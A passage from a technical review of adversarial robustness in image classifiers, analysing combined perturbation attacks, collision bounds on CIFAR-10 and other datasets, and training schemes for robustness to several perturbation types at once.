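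Theorem 4 turns this into a proof for linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and *x*₀ the largest. It constructs an input that withstands both pure attacks but not the mixed one. Measure the classifier's total in units of the most that the full L-infinity attack can take off it, and suppose the total is 1.1. The noise alone leaves 0.1. Suppose the most harmful swap also takes off 1 and involves a position next to *x*₀. This swap alone leaves 0.1 too. With *N* = 49, it uses only 2/49 of the spatial budget, so the attacker can still use 47/49 of the noise budget. The total becomes

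$$1.1-1-\tfrac{47}{49}\approx-0.86,$$

and the answer flips. Inputs like this occur with positive probability, so the affine error is strictly higher than the union error. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, which could be tiny.

### Measurements on trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh ran affine attacks on joint models trained on the more damaging of two perturbation types for each image. They used the CIFAR-10 budgets from their joint-training experiment and an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST. For rotations and translations, they drew random angles of up to 30β degrees and random shifts of up to 3β pixels, attacked each resulting image with the remaining noise budget, and kept the worst result.

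| Dataset and perturbation types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 points |

The large losses with spatial perturbations fit Theorem 4, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that mixing L-infinity and L1 perturbations is no stronger than choosing one of the two for each image, which is expected if the network is nearly linear around each image.

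The 3.1-point difference doesn't quite support that conclusion. The test used 1,000 images, so the mixed attack succeeded on 31 more than the pure attacks did. Both attacks were probably tested on the same images, in which case each of the 31 is an image on which the mixed attack succeeded and the pure attacks failed. With two separate samples of 1,000, chance could easily produce a difference this large.

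Imperfect attacks could still explain the difference. The affine attack is an additional search, and some of the 31 images may have had a damaging pure L-infinity or L1 change that the earlier searches missed. Rerunning the pure attacks with the same extra computing time would show how many. The result fits a network that is close to linear but not exactly so, where mixing has a small added effect. That effect is still more than half of the 5.1-point gap between the same network and the specialists without mixing.

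Tramèr and Boneh give no such figure for L*p* attacks on MNIST because of gradient masking, where the loss gives gradient-based attacks no useful direction and the network looks more robust than it is.

### Full budgets on the same image

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition*, objected that splitting the budgets restricts the attacker unreasonably. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person with or without faint noise, so they let the attacker apply the full rotation and translation and then the full L-infinity change.

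They proved that no linear classifier without a constant term can then exceed 50% accuracy on the distribution with one strong feature. Noise of 2η reverses any weak feature, so putting weight on positions that *x*₀ can't reach only reduces accuracy. Leaving a reachable position without weight doesn't help either, because the attacker can move *x*₀ there, where it has no effect. The best remaining choice is equal weight on all reachable positions, but the reversed weak features then outweigh *x*₀. The theorem assumes *x*₀ can move to an eighth of all positions, which would be 128 in a CIFAR-10 image, while shifts of up to 3 pixels allow only 49. It also doesn't cover non-linear classifiers, and Rowe and colleagues expected that deeper networks might do better.

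Their experiments support this. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture against different attacks, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The L-infinity budget was about 8/255, and the spatial attack allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels.

| Attacks used in training | L-infinity | Rotation-translation | Union | Both in full |
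|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Rotation-translation | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both in full on every image | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Random choice of L-infinity, rotation-translation or both | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

In union accuracy, the network trained on the worse of the two attacks came within about 3 points of the weaker specialist, but its accuracy fell another 36 points when both attacks were applied to the same image. Most of its robustness to each attack alone therefore didn't carry over to the combination.

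Changing the training recipe avoided much of this weakness. Choosing at random in training between the pure attacks and the combined one raised accuracy against the combined attack from 14.3% to 35.3%, and lowered union accuracy by only 0.7 points. The images, network design and test budgets were the same.

Training only on the combined attack did worse, even against that attack. This part of the result is less certain because, on MNIST, combined training did slightly better than the random choice at two of the three penalty strengths tested, and Rowe and colleagues trained each network from a single random starting point.

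The true accuracies under the combined attack may also be lower than these. Their attack first looked for the most damaging rotation and translation without noise, then added noise to that one image. A less damaging rotation might have left the image more vulnerable to noise. Tramèr and Boneh's attack tried noise on every sampled rotation, although with smaller budgets. Both studies also used networks that are much less robust to L-infinity attacks alone than the best current specialists.

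### Colour changes and the order of attack

An attacker can also combine colour changes with an L*p* attack. As *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out, L*p* attacks change each pixel separately by a small amount, while a colour attack applies one function to every pixel and can make large, uniform changes. Using both lets the attacker produce many pictures that neither attack can produce alone.

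Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, applied up to six changes in sequence: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation by up to 10 degrees, and L-infinity noise. Each change could use its full budget, which for hue was the entire colour wheel. Their attack used gradient steps to find the most damaging setting for each change in turn. It also searched for a damaging order by giving each change a weight for each place in the sequence and adjusting the weights to raise the loss.

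They used the same attack for training, further training an L-infinity specialist on images with all six changes applied in random or learned order. The table shows accuracies for a 50-layer CIFAR-10 network.

| Training | Clean images | L-infinity alone | Five changes without noise, learned order | All six, random order | All six, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
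| L-infinity | 87.0% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| All six, random order | 82.3% | 38.7% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| All six, learned order | 82.1% | 41.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

L-infinity training reduced accuracy against the five colour and rotation changes from 44.2% to 21.3%. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only about 8 points of this loss.

When an attack combined all six changes, searching for a damaging order lowered the accuracy of the three adversarially trained networks by 7 to 11 points. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues also paired noise with each of five other changes and tried both orders. Adding the noise last fooled an L-infinity specialist more often in all five pairs. When noise was paired with contrast, the network misclassified 48.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly if the noise came first, and 58.2% if it came last.

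Part of this effect comes from how the attack searches for changes rather than from the order itself. Adding brightness and then noise produces the same pictures as adding noise and then brightness, except where pixels reach black or white. Yet the attack fooled the model on 56.5% of the images when it added noise last, and on only 50.9% when it added noise first. This is probably because the attack tunes each change to the picture it has at that moment, so noise added first is tuned to a picture that the brightness change then alters.

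They also found that an attack's success depends heavily on how its settings are searched. When they tuned the settings one after another, the six-part attack in random order fooled 88% of the images that the CIFAR-10 L-infinity specialist had classified correctly. When they tuned all the settings together, it fooled only 58%, even though the allowed changes were the same. Accuracies under long chains of attacks are therefore loose upper limits on true robustness.

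Some changes to an image, such as nightfall, have no simple formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a separate model to imitate each such change and applying one model to the output of another. This produces training images for combinations of natural conditions that are hard to photograph, such as a street sign in the dark with low contrast. The method doesn't require any images of the combination.

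In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, training on the chained changes made networks more robust to them but lowered L-infinity accuracy from 49.2% to 38.7% with random order and to 41.9% with learned order. They interpret this as a sign of a trade-off between L-infinity and colour or rotation changes. But every training image carried all six changes, so the network no longer trained on noise alone. In Rowe and colleagues' experiments, training only on combined attacks lowered L-infinity accuracy by 13 points compared with the specialist, while including the pure attacks reduced this loss to under 4 points. Although the perturbations were different, this suggests that part of the loss in Hsiung and colleagues' networks came from training only on combined changes.

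## Whether real image data force the conflict

Tramèr and Boneh's exclusion theorem depends on collisions between attacks on different classes. Researchers can look for such collisions in a collection of photographs by comparing the images in pairs.

### A test for two images

Suppose an L-infinity attacker changes a photograph of a horse while an L1 attacker changes one of a deer. The two collide if both can reach the same picture. At each pixel value, the L-infinity attacker can cover up to ε∞ of the difference between the photographs, and the L1 attacker has to cover whatever is left. A collision is therefore possible exactly when the leftovers add up to no more than the L1 budget:

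$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\big(|x_i-x'_i|-\varepsilon_\infty,\;0\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1 .$$

Here *x* is the horse and *x*′ the deer. Each pixel value in the picture that both attackers reach lies between the corresponding values in the two photographs, so it stays within the allowed range from 0 to 1.

The formula stays the same if the attackers swap animals, so every such collision comes with a second one. With both collisions, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the four combinations of animal and attack, as in the exclusion proof.

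The formula agrees with the earlier results for the artificial distribution with 10,000 weak features and α = 2. Colliding inputs there differ by 2 in the strong feature and by 0.04 in each weak one, so an L-infinity budget of 0.04 leaves a difference of 1.96 in the strong feature for the L1 attacker to close. An L1 budget of 2 is enough for that, but the earlier budget of 1.95 is not, which is why a joint classifier could avoid the conflict there.

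Collisions between two L1 changes, or between two L-infinity changes, don't count here because they defeat a specialist too.

### A typical pair of CIFAR-10 images

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured how far CIFAR-10 images are from their nearest neighbour in another class. The average L2 distance ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, and the mean over the ten classes is 9.5. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from that mean.

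A distance of 9.5 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values is a difference of 0.17 at each value. Real differences are uneven, and the sum in the test depends on how uneven they are.

| How the difference is spread | Sum of leftovers at ε∞ = 8/255 | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all values | About 430 | 12 |
| Like a bell curve around zero | About 330 | 12 |
| Concentrated in as few values as possible | At least 85 | 12 |

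Even in the last case, the L1 attacker would need seven times the usual budget. With the bell curve, the two images would collide only if the L-infinity budget rose to about 0.33, ten times its usual value. This is the distance to the nearest image of another class, so most pairs are further apart.

The figure of 85 comes from a bound that holds for any pair. No pixel value can differ by more than 1. If a value differs by *t* and *t* is at least ε∞, then *t*² − ε∞² = (*t* − ε∞)(*t* + ε∞), which is at most (1 + ε∞) times the leftover. If *t* is smaller than ε∞, the leftover is zero and *t*² − ε∞² is negative. Adding up all the values gives

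$$\text{sum of leftovers}\;\ge\;\frac{D^2-d\,\varepsilon_\infty^2}{1+\varepsilon_\infty},$$

where *D* is the L2 distance between the images. At the usual budgets, the right-hand side exceeds 12 whenever *D* is above 3.92. Two CIFAR-10 images further apart than that can't collide under L1 and L-infinity changes, however their differences are arranged. This makes published L2 measurements useful for the mixed case.

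### Published results for single norms

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of house numbers cut from street photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Distance that rules out collisions | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
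|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images. Two are copies of the same image with different labels, and the third is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

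Yang and colleagues also proved that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change of size up to *r*. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class, and a change smaller than *r* can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and L-infinity robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification.

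We can infer little about mixed collisions from these distances. Two images that are 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance might differ by that much at a single pixel value and by less than 8/255 everywhere else. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 could then remove all but 0.18 of the difference, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 12 could easily cover the rest.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied their optimal-transport formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, which for CIFAR-10 were cats and horses. They counted two images as indistinguishable if they were no more than twice the budget apart. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error stays at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. For MNIST, it is almost always zero until the budget reaches the absolute limit of 0.5.

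Dai and colleagues extended the calculation to more than two classes. They link images from different classes whenever an attacker can turn all of them into the same picture. Each image *v* gets a probability *q*ᵥ that the classifier labels it correctly under attack, and within each linked group these probabilities can add up to at most 1. A computer then finds the values that maximise overall accuracy:

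$$\max_{q\ge0}\;\sum_v p_v\,q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every linked group } e,$$

where *p*ᵥ is the share of the data that image *v* makes up. Suppose a horse, a deer and a frog are equally common. If any two of them can collide but all three can't meet in one picture, a classifier that sometimes guesses can be right half the time on each. If all three can meet, accuracy falls to one third.

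On the CIFAR-10 training set with an L2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million such three-way collisions and 10 million four-way ones, but including them didn't change the lower bound on the error. At a budget of 4, birds and deer were the hardest two classes to separate, and frogs were hard to separate from either.

They give the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 as zero at L2 budgets of 1 and 2. This is probably rounded, because they also give zero for MNIST at a budget of 2, where their more detailed results for three of the digits show 0.45%.

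All three papers report results for one norm at a time. The theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues would also cover an attacker who can choose between L1 and L-infinity, since it allows almost any set of changes around each image. For a first estimate, the existing L2 results are enough. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can make any two images collide if they are at most 4 apart, and at the usual budgets mixed collisions require a distance below 3.92. Every mixed collision in CIFAR-10 is therefore among the L2 collisions that Dai and colleagues counted, and those force almost no errors. So on the training images, a joint classifier could match the best specialists almost exactly.

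The joint networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since they reached 100% accuracy on their training images.

### Why separated images don't settle the question

Samples from the artificial distribution pass the same test by a much wider margin than photographs do, even though no classifier can be robust to both L-infinity and L1 perturbations on that distribution.

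Two inputs are drawn, one from each class, again with 10,000 weak features and α = 2. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the inputs differ by more than 1 on average in each of them. Subtracting the L-infinity budget of 0.04 from each difference leaves a total of about 10,900, far more than the L1 budget of 2.

| | Typical sum of leftovers | L1 budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest image of another class (bell curve) | 330 | 12 | 28 |
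| Artificial distribution, two random inputs | 10,900 | 2 | 5,400 |

A larger sample wouldn't reveal the conflict either. Two random inputs from opposite classes are about 141 apart in L2 distance, and among 50,000 inputs the closest such pair would still be about 135 apart. Colliding pairs exist in the distribution, but both members of a pair almost never appear in the same sample.

The distance between random inputs mostly reflects noise in the weak features, whereas the attacks exploit the much smaller difference between the class averages. A classifier that labels each input by its nearest training example would have perfect union accuracy on these 50,000 inputs, but on new inputs it would do only slightly better than guessing, even without an attack. Separation therefore shows that some function fits the sample, but that function may be useless on other inputs.

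Yang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that their theorem covers all the inputs a distribution can produce, while they measured only the images in a dataset. They also point out that the artificial distribution isn't truly separated, because a normal distribution has no outer limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. They found no close pairs of photographs between the test and training sets, so they think such pairs must be rare and expect high robust accuracy to be possible on these test sets.

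It is reasonable to guess that a robust classifier exists for new photographs, but the distances alone can't establish this. New inputs from the artificial distribution are also far from every training input of the other class. The conclusion requires assuming that the dataset represents everything the distribution can produce, and this assumption fails badly in the artificial example.

For the same reason, lower bounds computed from a dataset tend to be too low. A classifier chosen to suit one sample does at least as well on that sample, on average, as the best classifier for the whole distribution. Dai and colleagues' results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show a small effect of this kind. At an L2 budget of 3, the lowest possible error was 8.8% with 1,000 training images per digit and 11.0% with the full training set, which is roughly six times larger. On the artificial distribution, a sample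 would give a bound of zero, although the true value is 50%.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, robustness to even a single norm generalised poorly from training images to test images. Their CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity training kept about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. With a different training method, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 43 to 26 points and raised the test figure from 48.6% to 52.3%. The best L-infinity specialist in Bunzel's 2026 count reaches 75.28%, so the data didn't force most of the shortfall that Yang and colleagues saw in 2020. Their results don't show how much of the additional loss from a second perturbation type is avoidable in the same way.

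Comparing dataset images also misses changes that alter the label people would give, if no image in the dataset looks like the result.

### The argument from human vision

Human perception is another reason to think that jointly robust classifiers exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that it supplies the labels for most datasets and is typically unaffected by small changes to an image. If people can label photographs correctly under both L-infinity and L1 attacks, then they are themselves classifiers that resist both.

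The premise is plausible at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. An L1 budget of 12 can turn four of an image's 1,024 pixels from black to white, and most people would probably still recognise the image. But the paper discusses small changes in general and doesn't measure people's accuracy under both attacks. The closest evidence is a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which people scored about 90% under an L-infinity attack that wasn't designed to fool them.

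Even if the premise holds, it rules out exclusion but not a smaller unavoidable cost. If people have a union accuracy of 90%, the best joint classifier does at least as well. The weakest of the best specialists can't exceed 100%, so the unavoidable cost is at most 10 points, about twice the 5.1-point gap that Tramèr and Boneh measured. If L-infinity specialists can't exceed 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues projected, the unavoidable cost would be zero. Neither 90% estimate is precise enough to distinguish a cost of zero from a cost of five points.

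Human vision also doesn't show that a network can learn joint robustness from 50,000 small photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that robust classifiers can exist without being learnable from the available examples. Its theorem describes a family of classification tasks with three properties:

- For every task, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- One learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered test inputs.
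- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and training samples.

In these tasks, the label depends on the signs of several features that the attacker can't reverse, but the learner isn't given the rule that connects them to the label. A separate feature always has the same sign as the label, so a learner can be accurate by using it alone, but that feature offers no protection under attack. If the label depended on 30 signs through an arbitrary rule, 50,000 examples would cover fewer than one in 20,000 of the roughly one billion sign combinations.

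The theorem concerns a single perturbation set, but the same idea can produce a trade-off between two. Suppose each input from Tramèr and Boneh's distribution also contained 30 numbers equal to +3 or −3, whose signs determined the label by such a rule. Neither attacker could flip any of these signs, so a classifier that used the rule would always be right under both attacks. But a learner's 50,000 training examples would almost never include the combination of signs in a new input, so it would have to rely on the strong and weak features instead. It could still train separate classifiers for L-infinity and L1 attacks with about 97.7% accuracy each, but its joint classifier would average about 50% at best. That is at least 47 points lower, even though perfect joint robustness is possible on this task.

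## Experiments that train one network on several perturbation types

Proofs and image distances do not establish how much performance networks lose in practice when they are trained to be robust to several perturbation types. Researchers first studied this by training a network on one type and attacking it with another. From 2019, they also trained single networks on several types at once.

### Early tests of single-type training

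In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues also tested rotations and shifts separately, which showed that shifts were mainly responsible for the weakness of their L-infinity-trained MNIST network. That network kept 34% accuracy against shifts alone, compared with 90% for the ordinary network, but the two were nearly equal against rotations alone, at 72% and 71%. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network did 7 points worse against shifts and 4 points worse against rotations, but it was also 12 points less accurate on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal, meaning that training for one has little effect on the other. This conclusion fits their CIFAR-10 results better than their result for shifted digits.

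In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) examined the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity perturbations. The network kept about 89% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. But an attacker who minimised the L2 norm of the change, or the number of altered pixels, could fool it with changes as small as those that fool an undefended network.

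Schott and his team proposed a different design called analysis by synthesis, which learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and labels an input according to which model can reproduce it best. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) reproduces figures showing that the design's two versions had opposite weaknesses. The standard version kept 80% accuracy under L2 changes of 1.5 but only 8% under L-infinity changes of 0.3. The binary version, which first turns every pixel black or white, kept 39% under the same L2 changes and 77% under the L-infinity changes.

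The way the two versions compare images probably explains this. The standard version measures closeness by Euclidean distance, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 8.4, far above the L2 budget of 1.5. The other version rounds each pixel to black or white, which undoes such a change wherever the pixel was already close to one of them. But an L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the halfway mark, and a budget of 1.5 is enough to flip nine fully black pixels, or more if some are already grey.

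### Four ways to combine attacks in training

With several perturbation types, someone has to decide which attacked versions of each image the network trains on. Tramèr and Boneh introduced two schemes in 2019. Both attack every image once with each perturbation type. The "max" scheme keeps only the version with the highest loss, while the "avg" scheme keeps all of them and averages their losses:

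$$\text{max:}\;\min_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_i\max_{r\in S_i}L(\theta,x+r,y)\Big],\qquad \text{avg:}\;\min_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{r\in S_i}L(\theta,x+r,y)\Big].$$

The max scheme corresponds to union error and the avg scheme to average error. Suppose the L-infinity attack on a photograph of a horse raises the loss to 2.1 and the L1 attack raises it to 0.4. The max scheme trains only on the L-infinity version, while the avg scheme trains on both, with an average loss of 1.25. If the L-infinity attack produces the higher loss on nearly every image, the max scheme rarely trains the network on L1 attacks.

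Maini and his co-authors proposed multi steepest descent, or MSD, which replaces the separate attacks with a single attack that can switch norms at every step. It computes the gradient of the loss once and builds a candidate step for each norm:

- The L-infinity step moves every number by the same amount in the harmful direction.
- The L2 step moves each number in proportion to its gradient.
- The L1 step moves only the few numbers with the steepest gradients, between 5 and 20 of them in these experiments.

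The attack moves each candidate back into its own norm ball if necessary, keeps the one with the highest loss, and continues from there:

$$r_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(r^{(t)}+v_p(r^{(t)})\big),\qquad r^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{r_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(\theta,x+r_p^{(t+1)},y\big).$$

Here *v*ₚ is the step for norm *p* and *P*ₚ is the projection into that norm's ball. A late switch between norms can undo much of the attack's progress. If the attack has already changed every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, projecting that change into an L1 ball of radius 12 removes about seven eighths of it.

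MSD's final change always lies inside one of the balls, so MSD represents the same attacker as the max scheme and doesn't cover mixed attacks. If every separate attack found its most damaging change, MSD could not find a more damaging one. Since the images and the objective are the same, any advantage of MSD over the max scheme must come from a better search or more stable training.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, proposed a scheme that picks one perturbation type at random for each batch and runs only that attack. Over many batches, this amounts to the same objective as the avg scheme. The max and avg schemes need more computation per update as the number of types grows, but this scheme does not.

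### The cost that Tramèr and Boneh measured

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture on L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, on L1 perturbations of 2000/255 (about 7.8), and on both. The standard L1 attack changes only one input value per step, which is too slow for training, so they built an attack that changes between 0.5% and 20% of the values per step. They drew this share at random because the network overfitted to the attack when the share was fixed.

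They tested each network on 1,000 images, using both gradient-based attacks and attacks that need only the network's answers.

| Training | Clean images | L-infinity | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

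With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 5.1-point gap between the max network and the weaker specialist is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.7-point gap between the two joint networks is too small to rank the schemes. The joint networks and the specialists have accuracies on clean images within about a point of one another, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the 5.1-point gap.

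The L1 specialist had a union accuracy of 53.1% without L-infinity training. Its L1 ball doesn't contain the L-infinity ball, since changing every input value by 4/255 gives an L1 norm of about 48. Adding L-infinity attacks to its training raised union accuracy by 8 points and lowered L1 accuracy by 3.7 points. The L-infinity specialist resisted few L1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh also combined L-infinity changes with rotations and shifts. For each training image, they used the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, a method from Engstrom and colleagues.

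| Dataset | L-infinity specialist | Spatial specialist | Union, max | Union, avg | Gap for max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.4% | 94.6% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.0% | about 83% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 5.3 points |

On MNIST, the max network lost 1.8 points of accuracy against L-infinity attacks but 9 points against spatial ones. The choice between the max and avg schemes explains little of this drop in accuracy, because the two networks had almost the same average accuracy, 87.6% for max and 87.3% for avg. The avg network trained on a spatial attack for every image, while the max network may seldom have trained on one, since ten random tries make a weak attack that would seldom have the higher loss.

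For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple classifier that their training failed to find. Their spatial attack rotates or shifts a photograph and fills the empty areas at its edges with black. A classifier could send images with these black areas to the spatial specialist and all others to the L-infinity specialist. They say this classifier would match the specialists' average accuracy of about 77%, whereas the avg network reached 73.0%. They suggest this may indicate a limitation of adversarial training.

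Their argument slightly overstates how well this classifier would do. A spatial attacker may also leave an image unaltered. The classifier would then send it to the L-infinity specialist, which misclassifies 8% of unaltered images. The spatial specialist probably fails on many of the same images, so the combination would still likely beat the avg network. If so, the loss in average accuracy is avoidable on these images. The example is weaker evidence about union accuracy, which also depends on whether the two specialists fail on the same images.

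### Perfect accuracy on the training images

Both joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images under the training attacks. On new images, the better one was wrong about 39% of the time when the attacker could choose the perturbation type.

The specialists' accuracy can't have dropped as much between training and test as the joint networks' did. Training accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the drop was at most 29 points for the L-infinity specialist and 34 for the L1 specialist. Training for joint robustness therefore hurt generalisation, meaning performance on new images, rather than the fit to the training set. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the joint networks may memorise more because they don't learn features that are robust to both attacks.

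This result rules out the simplest capacity explanation, that the network is too small to fit both kinds of attacked image. A larger network might still generalise better.

Perfect training accuracy doesn't rule out a conflict in the wider population of photographs, because a network could also memorise a sample from Tramèr and Boneh's artificial distribution. Training on more images would help distinguish the two explanations. The gap should shrink as the training set grows if photographs contain features that survive both attacks and 50,000 examples are too few to learn them, but a gap should remain if no such features exist.

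Stronger attacks at test time may also explain part of the drop. The training attacks took 10 steps for L-infinity and 20 for L1, while the gradient-based test attacks took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Running the test attacks on the training images would show how much of the drop came from stronger attacks and how much from new images.

### How much the scheme matters

Maini et al. and Madaan et al. each compared several training schemes on CIFAR-10. Maini et al. used an 18-layer network and budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Madaan et al. used a larger 28-layer network and budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and about 7.8 for L1.

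| Experiment and training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini, L-infinity only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Maini, avg | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Maini, max | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Maini, MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Madaan, L-infinity only | 44.9% | 55.0% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| Madaan, avg | 34.1% | 65.7% | 61.3% | 34.1% |
| Madaan, max | 39.9% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 39.7% |
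| Madaan, MSD | 43.5% | 63.1% | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Madaan, random sampling | 35.1% | 66.9% | 61.8% | 35.0% |

MSD had the highest union accuracy in both experiments, but the order of max and avg differed between them. In Maini's experiment, the max network was less robust than the MSD network to all three perturbation types, and its union accuracy was 12 points lower. Max and MSD represent the same attacker, so this difference must come from the search and the training. Maini's team had already tried to help the max and avg schemes by reducing the L2 budget in training to 0.3, and they stopped the max training early.

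Some schemes were also harder to tune than others. On MNIST, Maini and his co-authors trained networks with many combinations of attack step sizes. The max scheme exceeded 40% union accuracy in a tenth of the runs, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. Gradient masking affected many of the MNIST networks.

In Madaan's experiment, the schemes mostly moved robustness from one perturbation type to another. The four joint networks had average accuracies between 53.6% and 54.6%, but their union accuracies ranged from 34.1% to 42.7%. L-infinity attacks almost entirely determined the union accuracy. The network trained with the avg scheme, which gives L-infinity only a third of the weight in training, was the weakest against L-infinity attacks and among the strongest against L1 and L2.

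As its objective suggests, random sampling reached a union accuracy within a point of the avg scheme's, but training took 5.5 hours instead of about 17. Madaan and colleagues then added a penalty for giving different outputs on differently altered versions of the same image, along with a second network that learns to generate helpful noise. These additions raised union accuracy from 35.0% to 41.4% and training time to 8.4 hours.

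All these figures are from 2019 to 2021, and later training recipes and larger networks gave different results. Croce and Hein took one network trained only against L-infinity perturbations and briefly fine-tuned it with each of the four schemes. The resulting union accuracies were within 2 points of one another, and a larger network later exceeded 51%.

Maini and his co-authors also trained an MSD network at Tramèr and Boneh's smaller budgets, with a similar wide architecture. Its union accuracy of 63.2% would reduce the gap from 5.1 points to 3.0. They tested it without random restarts, believing that this matched the earlier tests, but Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10. In Maini's experiments, up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so the improvement might disappear if both networks were attacked with the same number of restarts.

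### Specialists and datasets change the gap

Some specialists in these experiments were poor, which distorts the gap. Maini's L1 specialist kept 69.1% accuracy under the type of attack used to train it, but only 7.9% when the team added attacks that don't use gradients. Using the 7.9% figure gives their MSD network a gap of −39 points. Leaving out the failed specialist gives a more sensible gap of 3.7 points, measured against the L-infinity specialist's 50.7%.

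The network trained only against L2 attacks was also less robust to them than it could have been. It kept 61.6% accuracy under L2 attack, while the avg network kept 65.0% and the MSD network kept 64.3%. Training on other perturbation types as well evidently didn't reduce L2 robustness here.

The measured gap also depends on which L-infinity specialist the joint network is compared with. Madaan's MSD network is 2.2 points below a specialist trained with standard adversarial training, but 6.2 points below one trained with the TRADES variant.

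Madaan and colleagues repeated their experiment on SVHN (house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The table compares union accuracies with that of the weakest specialist given standard adversarial training, which was the L-infinity specialist in each case.

| Dataset | Weakest specialist | Avg | Max | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
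| SVHN | 46.2% | 20.4% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.6% | 23.6% | 29.8% | 29.4% |

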